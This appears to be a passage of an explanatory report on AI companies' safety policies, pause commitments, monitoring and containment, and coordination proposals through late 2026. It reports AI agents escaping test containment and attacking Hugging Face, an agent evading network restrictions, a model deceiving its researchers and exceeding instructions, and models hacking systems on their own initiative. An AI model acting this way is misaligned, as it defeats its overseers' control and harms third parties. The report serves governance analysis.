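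2. They compared the results with the threshold. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 had crossed it, but could not rule that out, so it acted as if the model had.
3. Crossing the threshold called for safeguards known as ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. In the plans that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, these include filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for misuse, and a rule that more than one person must approve access to the model's weights.
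4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic released the model on May 22 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If the safeguards hadn't been ready, its policy at the time would have required the company to find an equally protective stopgap or withhold the model.

Other companies' thresholds have had similar effects. In July 2025 OpenAI added safeguards to its ChatGPT agent because it could not rule out that the agent had reached the "High" level for biological risk. By December, the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. Google DeepMind began testing for hacking ability more often after Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to one of its thresholds. Following these rules took effort and money, but in each case the result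 was a better-protected release.

Nobody outside a company has to agree to its decision about whether to continue development. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make this decision by themselves. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger. At OpenAI, a group of safety staff makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

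A company can also waive a rule by changing it. Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

Executives can also avoid a rule by not saying whether a model has crossed the threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models had reached "Critical", its highest danger level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and said it was reviewing the incident.

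### How the promises to halt changed

The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included conditions for halting both development and release, as METR found when it compared them. The wording has changed since then:

| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: will "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind | 2026: will delay in two situations that depend on rivals, and would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
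| OpenAI | 2023: will not develop a model further if its risk is still critical after safeguards | 2025: will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a rival does without them |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: would "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections | 2025: its response "may involve" putting them on hold |

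PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise. The second version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The third version, from February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the third version the policy's most significant update yet.

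Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are in the second group, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own promises are to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

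The threshold for automated research shows how much the new version asks of Anthropic. A model crosses it in one of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

If models normally become nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace of progress would mean they become 81 times as effective in a year. In July Anthropic also clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold if AI's contribution only offset the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

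In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which puts the company close to the second test's threshold. But METR measured well-defined tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Crossing it would not automatically stop development. Anthropic would have to get an outside review if its public risk report left out too much for readers to judge the danger, and would have to delay only if one of its two conditions about rivals held.

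OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI had to test a model at least every time the effective computing power used to train it doubled. It could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if the risk was high or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the separate limits for release and further training.

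In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the two lower grades from its framework and removed mass persuasion from the risks it covered. It kept a rule for halting development at the Critical level but had not yet specified the safeguards that would let work resume. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the worst risks. That August, when its Astra model may have reached the Critical level for hacking, the company decided it needed a broader approach.

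eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. OpenAI had to design many of the safeguards for this level after its models may already have reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one of them, a monitoring system that uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that pays this much has not treated its threshold as decoration, but it would have been safer to write the requirements first.

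Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 always offered an alternative to a halt, such as more precise tests. The second version, from February 2025, weakened the wording from "would" to "may". The third, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company, where dangerous research automation would appear first.

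### What if a rival doesn't stop?

OpenAI's best-known promise about rivals is older than any of these frameworks. In its 2018 charter, the company worried that the final stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

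This would be a remarkable sacrifice, but OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is safe enough and close enough. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and pulled ahead of OpenAI in important areas in early 2026, but OpenAI has kept competing with it. In November 2023, according to Reuters, the board that had just dismissed Altman asked Amodei about merging the two companies, but he declined.

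A 2025 clause in OpenAI's rules allows the company to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival.

These conditions make the clause better than an unconditional permission to copy the least careful company. But several developers have no framework, so the trigger would be easy to meet once one of them had a sufficiently capable model. Other companies might then cite OpenAI's lower requirements as a reason to reduce their own.

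Anthropic added a similar exception in a footnote in October 2024. It might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total danger. Google DeepMind also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite goes further than these exceptions. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop unless a rival's conduct gave it an excuse. Now it has to delay only if its rivals' conduct makes delay safe for it:

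- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed to make a strong case that the model is safe, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

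A promise to stop would matter most in a close race with at least one careless competitor, but neither condition covers that case. The first condition is unlikely to hold because OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, and a single reckless developer near the frontier would rule out the second.

Anthropic justifies the change with its usual argument that a company pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument against pausing alone for long, but a weaker one against pausing for a few weeks to finish a particular safeguard, because the company would lose far less ground.

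### Safety cases before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule, under which its staff would have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results.

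Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term for an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of releasing a system for a particular use is acceptable. OpenAI would require the argument earlier, because its models had already caused harm during training and testing. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process works:

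1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, keep the model inside an isolated computer environment, and monitor what it does.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
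4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could undermine the case.

This improves on asking whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company has to show that continuing is safe. In August, OpenAI had only expected its staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. An automatic pause doesn't depend on someone being willing to interrupt an expensive run, although staff may be able to avoid it by acknowledging the alert.

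The guidelines leave open how convincing a safety case must be. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. In September it was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

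The people with vetoes also all work for OpenAI. The head of safety, Saachi Jain, also supervises the leaders of its work on dangerous capabilities, according to a company statement in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI made the statement while denying that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. The board's safety committee can see the documentation, and auditors are to get enough access to check it, but Bu does not say that either has a veto.

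A dissent report is useful only if employees feel free to dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information or going beyond their mandates with outside groups, and write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were defending themselves, so their account is not neutral. But even an unfounded fear of dismissal would make employees less likely to write a critical report.

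Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises the more basic objection that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. A company could then carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

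Westover also compares waiting for a model to look dangerous with driving at full speed towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection because they apply during training as well as at release, but they do not address the first one. Until researchers can measure alignment better, the individual vetoes may matter more than the documents.

### Do the rules weaken when they begin to bind?

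The history of these frameworks supports two different explanations. One is that companies write strict rules while the dangers are distant and relax them when compliance is about to become burdensome. The other is that nobody knew how to write such rules in 2023, and experience has made them better.

The timing of Anthropic's changes supports the first account. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

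In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for most of the smaller changes. The three-month schedule had pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them. Mass misuse was less likely to come from an insider stealing the model than from a trick that got past the filters for every user. The first policy had also required a safety margin large enough to keep a model from crossing a threshold while developers increased its effective computing power up to sixfold. Anthropic later admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, which was a good reason to revise the requirement.

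Some revisions also made the rules stricter. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, which shows why such reviews are useful. OpenAI's new training requirements are stronger evidence of tightening, because the company added them when they were already delaying its research.

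Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause, however, was competition rather than bad drafting. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen". It therefore weakened the rule before the rule had forced it to stop, because it expected that this might happen. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so openly, since a promise it did not intend to keep would have been worse.

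Overall, the companies have become more willing to explain and document risks but less willing to promise in advance that they will stop. OpenAI's guidelines are the main exception so far.

An outside reviewer could help show which account is closer to the truth by applying Anthropic's 2025 policy to every model the company has trained since February 2026. If the old rules would have delayed none of them, the rewrite has done little to reduce safety so far. If they would have stopped a model that Anthropic went on to use, the first account becomes much more convincing. Dated drafts and test results would also show whether Anthropic began rewriting a rule before or after it knew that a model was close to the threshold.

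At the end of November, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this could limit runaway self-improvement, although the wait is much shorter than the 60 days or more that Amodei wants for the industry. The rule is unusually easy to check, at least for an evaluator with access to Anthropic's records. It will first be seriously tested when a rival releases a better model during those two weeks.

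## When have companies actually paused or held back a model?

Developers have delayed or restricted releases since 2019, but they have rarely stopped training. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, for two weeks and then for 11 days, each time after its agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Anthropic has mostly held back by limiting who can use a finished model.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

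In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little by waiting because it had no product to sell, and its caution didn't delay others for long. By August, two young computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy.

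Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly because it worried about setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, it may have missed the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot.

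### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It decided not to sell the model to the public. It gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

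Anthropic restricted Mythos because of test results, before anyone was known to have used the model in an attack, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. That makes Mythos the best example of a company holding back a valuable model before it did any harm. The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. It gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, but it also won goodwill from some very large customers, and it might have rationed such a big model anyway because it was short of computing power.

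Anthropic's own researchers could still use Mythos, so the restriction did little to slow the company's progress towards a stronger model. But it was easy to check, since anyone can find out whether a model is on sale.

OpenAI has adopted the same kind of restraint. By August, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme also reserves its strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders. Limited release may have spread because developers give up much less than they would by stopping work.

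### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack.

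OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. It began a security response on July 5, after an internal service failed, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). But Kahn writes that it discovered the attack on Hugging Face only on July 20. It then held back in several steps:

1. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
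2. In late July it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.
3. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It slowed Astra's development and paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
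4. On August 18 it disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of development over safety.

The dates suggest that the pause was, at least in large part, a reaction to Hugging Face, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause began in late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

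OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The commercial damage seems to have been small. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September, about a month after OpenAI slowed its development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11, Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

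Outsiders could not have checked the pause while it was happening, because OpenAI disclosed it only afterwards. Even then, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" training, although the two-week pause had already ended. The incident itself received much better scrutiny, as METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each published their own investigation.

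OpenAI's rivals did not follow. Anthropic said, according to Axios, that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed hacks that their models carried out on their own initiative. ABC News points out that the developer in those cases had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake, so only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test. That gave Anthropic some reason to see its own problem as different. But a developer that connects a model to the internet by mistake has also lost control of what the model can reach.

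### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline got around the company's network restrictions during a training task and sent questions to a public chatbot. The harm was trivial compared with the harm in July, but OpenAI had spent the previous two months strengthening these controls, and Kahn concludes that the improvements were not enough.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that the pause also covered using those models with tools. Micah Carroll, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, wrote that "all inference" for them had stopped, meaning the company was not running them at all. This pause was broader than the one in August, which had let many kinds of work continue.

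This pause was also easier for outsiders to follow, because OpenAI disclosed it on September 25, while it was still in force. OpenAI set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and attacking the repaired system to look for other gaps. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met these conditions.

OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response. The monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the task. If this was the most serious kind of alert, they missed the company's 30-minute target by about two hours.

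The pause did not stop product launches. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before September 29, so they must have come out while training of its most capable models was suspended. A company with finished models ready to sell can pause training for 11 days fairly easily, but OpenAI describes the decision as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

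Outsiders also had reason to doubt that they knew about every incident. On September 16, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A week later, the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions about it.

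### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

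OpenAI's decision is the clearest case of a developer abandoning a release because of how a model behaved in tests. OpenAI sacrificed less than it seems, because an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. A company that cared only about sales might also have held it back. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, when it was useful for OpenAI to look responsible. Neither point shows that OpenAI invented the safety concern.

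GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers who would have got GPT-6.1 in October waited roughly two to six weeks longer for an upgrade. Outsiders can verify that GPT-6.1 never went on sale, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how badly it behaved and how much better its successor is.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its fullest account of the controls it introduced after these incidents. The company relies on different protections during research, during use by staff, and after release.

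During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. Research can also involve far more agents than an ordinary customer would use, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI says it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids flow.

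日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI sees a major change in risk when staff start using a model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Containment protects much less at that point, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring.

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would not have helped much in September if the delay came from people deciding what to do. Work now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, which is more useful because nobody has to decide to stop under pressure.

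Containment will probably fail again. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new barriers, and the models found new paths to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses in its own tests, but each stronger model may find some that earlier models missed.

### Anthropic's unilateral steps

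Amodei's November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. These include admitting embedded evaluators, who have begun work, and promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors.

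The evaluators could reveal a problem, but only the waiting period automatically causes a delay. It limits how Anthropic uses a finished model but doesn't affect how soon the company trains one. Amodei also writes that the company hopes to "formalize" its steps over time, so for now it can change them fairly easily.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Its decisions to hold back the first Claude and Mythos support this claim to some extent, though nobody can measure any sales it lost. He does not want Anthropic to hold back much more on its own, because he considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

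### The cryptography findings

The latest case began when Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models in the second half of 2026, each discovered mathematical flaws in some widely used encryption. Both told the US government. On December 3, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked them to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

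Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement two days later. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by staff, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

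The companies defended continuing the research because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the affected system. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their case is stronger than most because a replacement already exists and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. But the same research could help attackers find the weakness, so the companies are withholding their methods.

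It remains unclear whether anyone paused. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause but that some labs may not have agreed. The NSA has since disputed reports that it made such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies argued publicly against slowing the research, which suggests that someone had at least raised the idea.

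VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government may have caused some delays that looked like companies' own decisions, which would make the record of voluntary restraint weaker than it appears.

### Before or after the damage?

| Case | Before or after an incident? | How long | What continued | Did a rival slow down? |
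|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Before | Nine months | OpenAI's research | No |
| First Claude, 2022 | Before | Almost a year | Safety research using the model | No; OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Before | No end date announced | Anthropic's own use | No, but OpenAI also limited some releases |
| August pause, 2026 | After | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and products | No |
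| September pause, 2026 | After | 11 days | Product launches | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Before release, after poor test results | Seven weeks until GPT-6.2 | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | None known |
| Cryptography findings, 2026 | Before any known attack | Continuing | Possibly the research itself | Both companies restricted access |

Companies have held back releases as a precaution, but they have stopped training only after something went wrong. One likely reason is that someone has to approve a release, and staff have test results to consider when that decision is made. A training run continues unless someone stops it, and until 2026 OpenAI had no comparable point at which its researchers had to justify continuing. Its new safety cases and reviews are meant to create such a point.

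The training pauses were also short, at about 25 days in total. That is less than 5 percent of the 18 months that Gan's racing labs take to go from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists. The pauses ended once OpenAI repaired its containment, which is much easier than making a model trustworthy. GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI withheld it over the model's own behaviour.

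These are only the cases that became public. A company might have paused without announcing it, although most would probably want the good publicity. Incidents after which nobody paused are also missing, and they matter more. For example, Anthropic and Meta both had models that hacked other systems, and neither company is known to have stopped training.

No company has yet spent long holding back a model that was both safe enough to sell and ahead of its rivals' models. Anthropic came closest with the first Claude, which it released once others had caught up. OpenAI's pauses ended before a competitor's release could put the company under the same pressure.

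No rival is known to have stopped training because OpenAI did. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the whole field could agree on safety standards. By September 11 he and his staff were discussing a pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui warned that agreement might be difficult.

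## Can rival companies agree to slow down together?

By early December 2026, no group of rival AI companies had agreed to slow down. Several of their leaders had publicly backed the idea, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, but no company had promised its rivals that it would develop AI at any particular pace. Such a promise would be hard to check, and US competition law might forbid it.

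### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

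The pause never happened. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so promising a six-month pause might have changed little for the company. Musk founded his own AI company the same year. By the letter's first anniversary, the institute was complaining that companies had instead invested vast sums in training larger models.

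The letter drew governments' attention more than it changed what the labs did. Few signatories ran a leading lab, and the letter gave those few no way to check on each other. Dario Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been too early.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next major appeal was a statement by the companies' employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, had 1,386 signatories by September, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

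The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because the world did not have them. Since the statement did not call for a slowdown yet, people who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign it, but it also did not commit their employers to anything.

Some of them wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race because nobody would stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved. He also valued the statement for creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows coordination may be needed. That helps if companies are racing partly because each assumes its rivals would refuse a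 deal. Sutskever warned that pacing AI development would work only if done internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published a plan for pacing with three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
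2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

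Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step is the one that would slow companies down, and Amodei did not propose a number for it. He said he hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability.

He gave two reasons for acting now. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

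Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to Berkowitz, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

A company can endorse pacing and still believe its own speed is already reasonable. None of the three endorsements that Berkowitz quotes included a limit, a start date or a list of the work that would slow down, and companies would find it difficult to agree on those details.

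### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy.

His challenge is partly fair, because any company may lawfully slow down by itself. But Amodei argued that companies need to slow down together, and a private deal to do that could get them sued. A company that refuses to slow down alone may therefore sincerely want a joint limit, or it may want only the good publicity.

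Over the next few months, Anthropic brought in evaluators and promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for research. OpenAI paused its most capable training in September, in response to a containment failure rather than to Sacks or Amodei. Neither company announced a lasting limit on its overall pace.

In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace in a year. The estimate is a poor test of whether the company changed course after September, because much of METR's evidence comes from before Amodei's essay or the weeks just after it.

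### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

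| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | The developer | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways |
| 2. Internal checks | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes problems |
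| 3. External checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4. Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

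The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies can work, so a company could double its pace and still comply. The Accord also has no capability threshold at which work must stop, and no penalty for violating it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

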